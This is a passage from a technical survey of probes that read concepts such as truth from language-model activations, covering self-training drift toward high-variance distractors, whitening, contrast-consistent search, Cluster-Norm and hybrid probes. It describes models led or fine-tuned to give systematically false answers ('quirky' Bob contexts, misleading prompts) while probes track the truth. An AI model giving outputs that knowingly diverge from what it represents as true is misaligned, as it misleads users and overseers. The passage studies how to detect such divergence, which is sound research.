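After pseudo-labelling, the concept component of the new direction is $\mathbb E[x_1\operatorname{sign}(x_1+\delta x_2)]$, which is about $\mathbb E|x_1|$. The tilt only changes the pseudo-labels of points near the boundary. For a given $x_2$, it shifts the average pseudo-label from zero to about $2f(0)\,\delta x_2$. Multiplying by $x_2$ and averaging gives the new distractor component, $2f(0)\,\delta V$. Each round therefore multiplies the tilt by $2f(0)V/\mathbb E|x_1|$, and the tilt shrinks only if

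$$V<\frac{\mathbb E|x_1|}{2f(0)} .$$

In the example, $\mathbb E|x_1|$ is 1.167 and $f(0)$ is 0.242, so the limit is 2.4. The distractor's variance of 10 is about four times that, so small tilts roughly quadruple each round.

| Concept means | Best accuracy | Concept's total variance | Largest stable distractor variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 84% | 2 | 2.4 |
| ±2 | 98% | 5 | 18.7 |
| ±3 | 99.9% | 10 | 339 |

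The limit rises steeply because $f(0)$ falls as the classes move apart. The cluster assumption requires a low density at the boundary, and the formula shows how much distractor variance is tolerable for a given gap.

The condition applies only to small tilts. With concept means of ±2, the distractor's variance of 10 is below the limit of 18.7, but self-training corrects only tilts of less than about 20° and makes larger ones worse. Four labels per class typically give a tilt of 29°, so the probe still drifts to the distractor. The typical starting tilt falls below 20° with about ten labels per class.

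The condition doesn't depend on the distractor's shape. A distractor with a single bell-shaped distribution and a variance of 10 forms no clusters, but it does nearly the same damage. The probe moves from 48° to 80° after one round and to 88° after two. Checking the activations for an unwanted pair of clusters would therefore miss some features that can capture a probe.

Hard pseudo-labels at least make some use of the gap between the classes. With raw scores as soft pseudo-labels, as in the formula from Li and colleagues, the tangent of the tilt in the example is multiplied by $V/2$ each round. The limit on $V$ is then the concept's own variance. For concept means of ±2, this lowers the limit from 18.7 to 5.

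### Minimising entropy

A researcher can also use unlabelled activations without assigning pseudo-labels, by adding an entropy penalty to the labelled loss:

$$L_{\text{lab}}(w)+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_j H\big(\sigma(w\cdot u_j)\big),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $H$ is highest when that probability is one half. The penalty falls as scores move away from zero in either direction, so it favours boundaries with few points nearby. Mey and Loog call this preference low-density separation and describe it as an instance of the cluster assumption.

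For a probe of length one, the average entropy in the example is 0.53 on the concept axis, 0.34 at a tilt of 48° and 0.22 on the distractor axis, so the entropy penalty decreases as the probe turns towards the distractor. The optimiser could also reduce the entropy by making $w$ longer without turning it, but that would increase the penalty on length, and a shorter $w$ is enough to produce large scores along the distractor.

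The labelled loss acts against this pull. With unlimited labels and a probe of length one, the logistic loss is 0.41 on the concept axis and 1.58 on the distractor axis. The concept axis remains the best direction until $\lambda$ reaches about 2.8. Beyond that, the best direction tilts towards the distractor, and above 3.8 even the distractor axis has a lower total loss than the concept axis. With only eight labels, the labelled loss is often lowest at a tilted direction, so a much smaller $\lambda$ can do the same harm.

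*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that entropy minimisation can instead remove a distractor completely. In the paper's setting, the distractor correlates with the label in the labelled data but is uncorrelated Gaussian noise in the unlabelled data. If the classes are well separated and the starting classifier is fairly accurate, most examples have scores far from zero. Adding distractor noise to a confident score moves it towards zero about as often as away from zero, and on average this raises the entropy. Gradient descent then reduces the distractor's weight to zero.

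The same reasoning applies to the two-coordinate model. With concept means of ±2 and a probe of length one, the concept axis is a local minimum of the entropy for any distractor variance, but a larger variance narrows the range of tilts from which the probe returns to that axis. With means of ±1, the concept axis is a local minimum only if the distractor's variance is below about 2.4.

The disagreement is therefore about the starting point. Chen and colleagues themselves give an example in which the starting classifier doesn't use the concept at all, and minimising entropy only makes it rely more on the distractor. Their main theorem requires the distractor to contribute less than a small constant, for which they suggest 0.03, to the variance of the score. If the distractor's variance is 10, a unit-length probe meets this condition only if it is tilted by at most 3°, which takes roughly 1,700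 labels per class. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments succeeded from much worse starting points.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour matched the digit in 95% of the labelled images and was random in the unlabelled ones. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. Increasing the match in the labelled images to only 97% reduced the starting accuracy to 72%, and self-training then lowered it to 67%.

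### When refitting changes nothing

The example refits the probe by difference in means, but most researchers would use logistic regression. If they fit it to all the pseudo-labels without a penalty, the probe may not move. As Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) explain in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, the old probe produced the pseudo-labels, so it already classifies them all correctly, and lengthening its weight vector lowers the loss without moving the boundary. This holds even with infinite data. In the example, a probe that starts at 48° would stay there.

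A penalty on the length of $w$ breaks the tie and lets the probe move. Kumar and colleagues tested self-training on data that change gradually over time, where the classifier has to move to stay accurate. Removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on yearbook photographs and from 88% to 46% on rotated digits, and adding more unlabelled examples didn't close the gap.

But the direction of the movement depends on the data. Oymak and Gulcu show that a ridge penalty, which penalises squared length, or early stopping makes self-training behave like power iteration, which finds the direction of greatest variance by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix. That direction separates the classes in their data, but it is the distractor in the two-coordinate example. Difference in means is the limit of ridge-penalised least squares as the penalty becomes very large, so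 a logistic probe with a moderate penalty should drift by an amount between zero and the drift in the table.

If self-training barely changes a probe, that doesn't show the pseudo-labels were right, because refitting the probe may leave wrong pseudo-labels unchanged too.

### Whitening

The same unlabelled activations can help if the researcher uses them only to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Whitening rescales the difference in means by its inverse:

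$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

In the example, whitening divides the concept component by 2 and the distractor component by 10. The four-label direction $(2,\sqrt5)$ becomes $(1,0.22)$, and its tilt falls from 48° to 12.6°. Accuracy rises from 53% to 79%, the same as with 100 labels per class and no whitening.

Whitening multiplies the estimate by the inverse covariance, whereas self-training with soft pseudo-labels multiplies it by the covariance. Whitening also doesn't require guessing which structure in the data is the concept, because the covariance shows how large random error is likely to be along each axis, which is useful for any concept.

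The researcher can also whiten during self-training, by applying $\Sigma^{-1}$ after each round. The stability condition then no longer depends on the distractor's variance and requires only that the concept's own variance be below the limit in the table. For means of ±1, the concept's variance is 2 and the limit is 2.4, so the condition only just holds and the correction is slow. A probe that starts at 12.6° moves to 11.6° after one round.

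Even with whitening, tilts above about 17° grow. A whitened round that starts at 48° ends at 77°, because most of the pseudo-labels already follow the distractor and rescaling the axes doesn't correct them. With four labels per class, random variation puts the starting tilt above 17° about one time in five, even when the first fit is whitened. With so few labels, whitening once and then stopping is safer. Cluster-Norm, a related method for label-free probes, normalises the activations within clusters.

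### What two coordinates leave out

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and each adds its own error to the difference in means. For $n$ labels in $d$ dimensions, with class means at distance 1 from the centre and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, Oymak and Gulcu's analysis gives a starting tilt of

$$\cot\theta=\frac{\sqrt{n/d}}{\sigma}.$$

With eight labels, 4,000 dimensions and $\sigma=1$, the tilt is 87° even without a distractor, and accuracy is 52%. Reducing the tilt to 45° with labels alone would take 4,000 labels. A real concept may be much better separated, but the formula shows why a researcher with few labels would want information beyond the labels.

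Unlabelled data can be very effective in that situation if there is no distractor. With an unlimited supply, $\cot\theta$ roughly doubles in each early round. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analyses a case where the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension and the noise is equal in all directions, so there is no distractor. With balanced classes, self-training comes close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true labels. It uses confident labels and large updates if there are few rounds, or soft labels and small updates if there are many. When one class is much more common, plain self-training falls well short. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, though simulations agree with it.

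Adding the distractor to the 4,000-dimensional case brings back the problem, although the extra dimensions hide the distractor at first. At the start, the probe's typical components are 1 along the concept, 1.1 along the distractor and 22 spread over all other directions. The first round multiplies each component by roughly the variance in its direction, which gives 2, 11 and 22. After the second round, the probe lies within 7° of the distractor axis.

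Whitening doesn't solve the problem of dimension either. It would divide the distractor component by 10 but leave the error in the other directions unchanged. It would also halve the concept component, because the concept's variance includes the gap between its classes.

Whitening also needs a good estimate of the covariance. With fewer unlabelled activations than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse, and directions with small estimated variances receive too much weight. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance, but this weakens the correction. In the two-coordinate example, adding 10 changes the variances from 2 and 10 to 12 and 20. With four labels, the tilt after whitening then rises from 12.6° to 34°.

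Finally, the example assumes that the distractor is unrelated to the label. If they instead agree on 60% of the labelled examples, the distractor's true gap is 1.2 rather than zero, and the tilt of the difference in means converges to 31° as the researcher collects more labels. If the unlabelled data have the same correlation, whitening reduces the tilt to about 4°.

### How unequal the variances are in language models

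In the example, one direction has five times the variance of another. The differences in language models are often much larger. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured them in six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using the participation ratio $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio equals 1 if one direction has all the variance, and it equals the number of dimensions if all directions have equal variance. It is 1.4 for both the two-coordinate example and the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance.

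The pattern varies with the model and the layer. In the three Qwen models that Quemy tested, a single direction dominates the middle layer, with ratios between 1.02 and 1.09, while the final layer is much more even. Pythia-70m has no such layer, and its ratio is at least 41 throughout. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar split. In models with very large values in a few dimensions, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance at the affected layers, whereas in Llama-3-8B and OLMo it takes hundreds of components at every depth.

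These dominant directions apparently have little to do with what the model computes. Quemy removed the variation along GPT-2's top two, keeping their average values, and the model's predictions barely got worse. He also pushed activations by the same distance along different directions and compared the output distributions before and after. They differed by an average of 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. The top directions also didn't correlate with a token's position or frequency. A probe that followed them might learn nothing that a person could name, which fits the result that a distractor needs only variance.

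Concepts can still be easy to read from the lower-variance dimensions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) trained labelled probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. At some layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two principal components held 98% of the variance. Probes restricted to those components performed at chance, while probes on the remaining dimensions were 96–99% accurate. A method that kept only the highest-variance directions would have missed even a property as obvious as language.

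A labelled probe with enough examples can ignore the dominant directions, as these did. Self-training by difference in means and clustering on raw activations are more vulnerable to them. The degree of vulnerability depends on the data as well as the model. All three studies measured variance over general text, and a set of short statements, each represented by its last token, could have a very different spectrum. Computing the spectrum takes no labels, so a researcher can check it before adding unlabelled activations to a probe's training.

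## Experiments without labels: which feature is found

In the two-coordinate model, methods that used only unlabelled activations found whatever had the most variance. Several methods train probes on language models without labels, so experiments can test whether this happens there too. They are the limiting case of the combined loss $L_{\text{lab}}+\lambda L_{\text{unlab}}$, with $\lambda$ so large that the labelled examples have no influence. If the unlabelled term finds the target concept by itself, adding it to a few labels should do little harm, but if it finds something else, the labelled term has to counteract it.

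### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS as a way to find knowledge encoded in a model when its output may be false. The method uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The researcher first turns each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, $x_i^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x_i^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ at the last token.

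The most obvious difference between the two groups of activations is that one group ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts each group's own mean:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^- .$$

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

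$$\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. Both terms are necessary, because a probe that always gives 0.5 has zero consistency loss and one that always gives 0 has zero confidence loss.

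To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ and predicts "yes" if the result is above one half. But swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss of a consistent probe unchanged, so training can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used labels to decide this in their evaluation, scoring both readings against the correct answers and reporting the higher accuracy. They also describe how conjunctions could in principle decide it without labels.

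Choosing the sign this way can make a poor probe look good. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) showed that some probes with random weights score well once labels have set their sign. Later studies therefore compare CCS with random probes.

### A simpler probe that behaves much the same

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency loss. It computes the difference $d_i=\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for each pair, finds the first principal component $v$ of these differences, and uses the sign of $v\cdot d_i$ to answer each question.

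Subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, such as their topic, length and tone. It should also remove much of the variance along the dominant directions that Quemy measured, if both texts have similar values along those directions. Contrast pairs therefore make truth more salient before anyone trains a probe.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods tend to agree. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of $\tilde\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ along some direction. Both have mean zero after normalisation, so

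$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb E[X^2]+\mathbb E[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. So a direction along which the differences vary a lot tends to have a low CCS loss. Emmons pointed out in 2023 that, in the original paper's results, the principal-component probe was about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

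### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, including T5 and GPT-J, and on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic, reading comprehension and common sense. They used up to 1,000 examples per dataset, 60% of them for training, and did ten runs, keeping the one with the lowest loss. The averages leave out one model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

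CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

Another experiment put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so here the probe tracked the correct answer better than the output did.

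These successes could be due to truth's logical consistency or to its salience. Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few other features in a language model satisfy the consistency properties of truth. They also found that truth tends to be salient, since the first principal component of slightly modified activations often captures it. When another feature is more salient than truth, CCS should still find truth if consistency is responsible, but should find the other feature if salience is.

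### Arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let $h(q_i)$ be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+)=h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i)$. Its consistency loss is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$, and its confidence loss is $\min\{h,1-h\}^2=0$ because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly $h$.

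A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A probe's answer to any question can be reversed by replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves. The sum of the two probabilities is then as far from one as before, so the consistency loss doesn't change. The confidence loss doesn't change either if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original version doesn't, and Roger noted that a probe forced to give the same output for every input therefore does best at 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a symmetric version, any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

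The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it. But with fewer training activations than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any balanced labelling. Which labelling it learns depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the geometry of the activations, none of which guarantees that the labelling will match the truth.

Roger also constructed several different probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy.

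### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then added distractors to the prompts of three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. They trained CCS, the principal-component probe and two-means clustering on pair differences, each with 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both prompts in a pair. With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted sentiment well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the prompts with the extra words. The principal-component probe and the clustering separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many of the CCS probes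 did so perfectly. The CCS runs differed only in their starting weights, and some found neither the word nor the sentiment.

The same random words had less effect when the correct answer was more salient. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's first principal component tracked the correct answer and the second tracked the random word. The principal-component probe and the clustering still gave mostly correct answers, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the random words. The outcome therefore depended on the relative salience of the two features in that model on that dataset.

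The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. Label-free probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The researchers found a similar pattern in most other combinations of model and dataset, although with T5-FLAN-XXL it appeared only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

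Farquhar and colleagues also ran logistic regression with labels, and it did well throughout, but they report its accuracy on the data used to fit it. That accuracy can be high even for meaningless labels when there are many dimensions. Laurito and colleagues provide better evidence because they held out 30% of the data when they repeated the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment correctly 94% of the time, compared with 53% for CCS and 51% for the principal-component probe, so the label-free methods missed sentiment information that was present in the activations.

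### Why an irrelevant word survives the subtraction

"Banana" affects a method based on pair differences even when both texts in a pair contain it. Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation based on combinations of features. Write $t=+1$ for a text that calls the review positive and $t=-1$ for one that calls it negative. Let $v=\pm1$ be the review's actual sentiment and $s=\pm1$ the random word. The statement is true when $t$ and $v$ match, so truth is the product $tv$. A model may also represent the product $ts$, which combines the answer with the random word.

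| Feature | Value in $x^+$ | Value in $x^-$ | Difference after subtracting the group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, $t$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | 0 |
| Random word, $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | 0 |
| Truth, $tv$ | $v$ | $-v$ | $2v$ |
| Combination, $ts$ | $s$ | $-s$ | $2s$ |

The word cancels out, but its combination with the answer remains, for the same reason that truth does. The CCS loss can't distinguish $2v$ from $2s$ by their form, so the probe tends to find the more salient one. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence from Marks (2024) that models represent such combinations, even for unrelated features.

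When Alice's opinion replaces the random word, $ts$ records whether the answer matches what she said. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggest that their probe may track only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" are the same word, rather than Alice's beliefs. Repeated words are common in ordinary text, so it would be useful for a model to represent this.

### Implied opinions and changes of wording

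An implied opinion is harder to detect from the words alone. In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used example questions in which Alice dislikes capitalism and so misclassifies texts about companies, but classifies other texts correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The principal-component probe and the clustering were mostly right on both companies and other topics.

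Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe consistently predicted Alice's wrong answers, and the principal-component probe was right about every company text. The prompt did reduce the accuracy of the model's own output on those texts, from 96% to 39%. As in the original experiment with misleading prompts, the probe stayed accurate while the output didn't. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B, with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, represents Alice's opinion less clearly. If so, the problem could get worse as models get larger, but nobody has shown this across model sizes within one family.

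The stated opinion also had a weaker effect in their experiments than in Farquhar's. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes fell to about chance on sentiment, but few predicted Alice's opinion instead, so a distractor can evidently make a probe less accurate without becoming the feature it finds.

The wording of the prompt matters even without a planted feature. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were true. Telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths improved the label-free probes, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues repeated this on TruthfulQA but found the results too variable to draw a conclusion, and they thought many of the questions were ambiguous.

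The result was clearer on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. With Mistral-7B, the principal-component probe was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 79% with either set of instructions. Logistic regression, which was trained with labels, was 81% accurate with all three prompts. Since truth was equally easy to detect with labels each time, the instructions apparently changed how salient it was.

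### Cluster-Norm

If distractors mislead label-free probes through their combination with the answer, removing that combination should help. Cluster-Norm does this by changing the normalisation:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, $\tfrac12[\phi(x_i^+)+\phi(x_i^-)]$.
2. Cluster these averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the $x^+$ activations and the $x^-$ activations separately to mean zero and unit variance.
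4. Train CCS or the principal-component probe on the result.

In the random-word experiment, the averages should separate into a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Truth can't form the clusters, because $tv$ is $v$ in one text and $-v$ in the other and cancels in the average. Within one cluster, $s$ is constant, so $ts$ has the same value in every $x^+$, and subtracting the mean removes it. Truth still varies within the cluster, so it remains.

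Laurito and colleagues tested the resulting probes on activations with ordinary normalisation, so the probes had to work without cluster information. The table gives their accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Probe | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 68% |
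| Principal component with Cluster-Norm | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the gap between CCS and the labelled probe in both experiments. Results on five other models were usually similar, although it made CCS worse on Phi-2 when Alice gave her opinion. It made almost no difference to the principal-component probe when Alice gave her opinion, and it didn't reduce the effect of wording on CommonClaim. Canavan and colleagues included it in their 2026 stress tests.

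The method assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the correct answer, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. This is a strong assumption for sentiment, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so a model could represent the review's sentiment $v$ in both activations. If the averages clustered by $v$, then $tv$ would be constant within each cluster, and the normalisation would remove truth along with the distractor. The good results on film reviews suggest this didn't happen there. Cluster-Norm also needs the distractor to form clusters, so it would have trouble isolating a distractor with a single bell-shaped distribution.

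### Which unlabelled data to use

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for label-free probes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The later version of the study covers 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

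The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes therefore had to carry over from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap each probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

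The floor was an average AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. Logistic regression on labelled contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap. CCS and the principal-component probe each recovered 54%, or an AUROC of about 0.71. Both used labels only to set the sign, so this is a success at predicting truth where the model's output is wrong.

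When Mallen and colleagues then trained the label-free probes on all the data, including Bob's questions and the hard ones, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and the principal-component probe 36% (AUROCs of roughly 0.58 and 0.65), even though correct labels were used to set the sign. The probes ought to have benefited from the added data, because training them needs no labels and the training data now resembled the test data.

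A likely reason is that the mixed data contain more competing features. Whether Bob would accept an answer depends on the combination of question and answer, as truth does, so this feature also survives the subtraction. On Alice's easy questions, truth coincides with what the model will output and may have few competing features. An earlier version of the study, which used only addition problems, found a similar drop and concluded that CCS and the principal-component probe gained nothing directly from being unsupervised.

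Choosing Alice's easy questions was therefore a form of supervision, although nobody labelled the individual questions for CCS. A researcher doing semi-supervised training also chooses which unlabelled activations to add, and may pick some because they resemble the difficult cases the probe will face. These results suggest that such activations can do more harm than activations from easy questions.

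The setting is somewhat artificial because fine-tuning taught each model only two characters, while a model trained on ordinary text has to represent the views of many. Mallen and colleagues also warn that the activations in their contrast pairs come from a token position that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of other people to be the lasting problem. Representing what different groups and individuals believe helps a language model predict their writing, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think there are many truth-like features, whereas Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be only a few, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. A few dozen labels could rule out even very many unrelated features, but not the beliefs of an expert who is almost always right.

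### Where salience appears in the network

Truth and similar concepts may be salient in only some of the layers where they are readable. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared labelled and label-free probes layer by layer in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They asked models which of two texts was better and built contrast pairs from the answers "1" and "2". The labelled probe was logistic regression on the pair differences, and the label-free probe was the first principal component of those differences. Human judgements provided the correct answers.

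On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, the labelled and label-free probes both reached an F1 score of about 0.8 at the last layer. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the labelled probe improved smoothly and neared its best score 40–50% of the way through the network. The label-free probe stayed near 0.5 in the early layers, then jumped to about 0.8. Within each family, the jump came earlier in larger models.

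Maiya and colleagues suggest that salience explains the difference. A labelled probe can find the preference if it is present in the activations, but a principal component finds it only when it is the strongest contrast between the paired texts. The preference's variance could therefore rise gradually across layers and still produce a sudden jump in the score at the layer where it becomes the strongest contrast. This hypothesis still needs a direct test, which would measure the variance along the preference direction at each layer and check whether it becomes the largest where the score jumps. If the explanation is right, adding an unlabelled loss term at a layer just before the jump would pull a probe away from the preference, while adding it a few layers later would help.

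Training without labels had an advantage when the concept was salient. Maiya and colleagues fitted labelled and label-free probes to Llama 3.1 70B on six datasets of text quality and common sense, then tested each probe on the other five. A label-free probe fitted to ratings of news summaries scored 0.99 on choosing the right ending for a story, compared with 0.87 for the labelled probe. Most label-free directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.7, ignoring sign, whereas similarities between labelled directions centred on zero. Training with labels apparently made the probes more sensitive to details of each task. On the dataset used for training, however, probes fitted with 5,000 labels were often more accurate than label-free probes.

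Despite this agreement between datasets, the label-free probes may not have found the direction the model itself uses to judge which answer is better. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's activation at every layer while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 compared answers. The F1 score of the models' own judgements changed by at most 0.03, whichever kind of probe had supplied the direction, so the models could evidently make the comparison without it. Other directions may carry the same information, or the probe's direction may reflect how the model assesses an answer already written, which could differ from how it chooses one.

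### Concepts that are not salient to the model

All these experiments look for truth or quality, which a language model has reasons to represent strongly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a concept with no such advantage. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels instead of a direction. It looks for a labelling of the whole dataset that makes each label easy for the model to predict from the others, with a penalty for contradictions:

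$$\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\{(x_j,y_j)\}_{j\neq i}\big)-(\text{number of contradictions}).$$

They then fine-tuned the model on these labels. On tasks such as judging whether answers to questions and mathematics problems were correct, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels.

For the harder case, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance at recovering this preference. The model can detect whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that the person cares about this. A few labelled pairs could reveal the preference, but an unlabelled loss term would still favour whatever feature is more natural for the model, such as the quality of the poem.

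## Experiments that mix a labelled loss with an unlabelled one

Without labels, probes tended to find whichever contrast was most salient. A labelled loss can correct this only if it has enough weight and if following the distractor makes the probe worse on the labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues combined the two losses on data with strong distractors, and on two of their datasets the probe followed the distractor at least as closely as the target. Their labels came from an easier task, though, which may explain part of the failure.

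### A hybrid probe and its distractors

Canavan and colleagues were interested in tasks that people can't reliably check. They assumed that a researcher has unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. They trained a hybrid probe to minimise the logistic loss on the easy number comparisons plus $\lambda$ times the CCS loss on the hard task. They compared it with a probe trained on the easy labels alone, with CCS alone, with the first principal component of the pair differences, and with the model's own answers to several kinds of prompt. A probe trained on correct labels for the hard task served as a ceiling.

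The experiments with distractors used the base Llama 3.1 8B model. All the probes used activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems. Choosing the layer this way requires knowing the correct answers, and it probably favours CCS, since Wen and colleagues found that its accuracy varies considerably between layers.

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three distractors to a randomly chosen solution. They either mentioned that a professor had given the same answer, changed the solution's punctuation, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

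The other two datasets contain natural distractors. LIAR consists of political statements from a fact-checking site, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which don't correlate with each other. Civil Comments consists of comments on news sites, labelled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features.

| Data | Target concept | Distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Professor's opinion | Most methods lose over 10 points of accuracy |
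| GSM8K | Correct solution | Punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of principal components track leaning more closely |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except one kind of prompting track toxicity about as closely or more so |

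The written results don't give separate numbers for the hybrid probe, but the statements about LIAR and Civil Comments cover every method except those named. On LIAR, the hybrid probe therefore tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even though the prompt was about correctness and part of the loss came from labelled true and false statements. The GSM8K results describe only "most" methods, so they don't show how much performance the hybrid probe lost. Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of training sometimes beats other approaches but isn't reliable.

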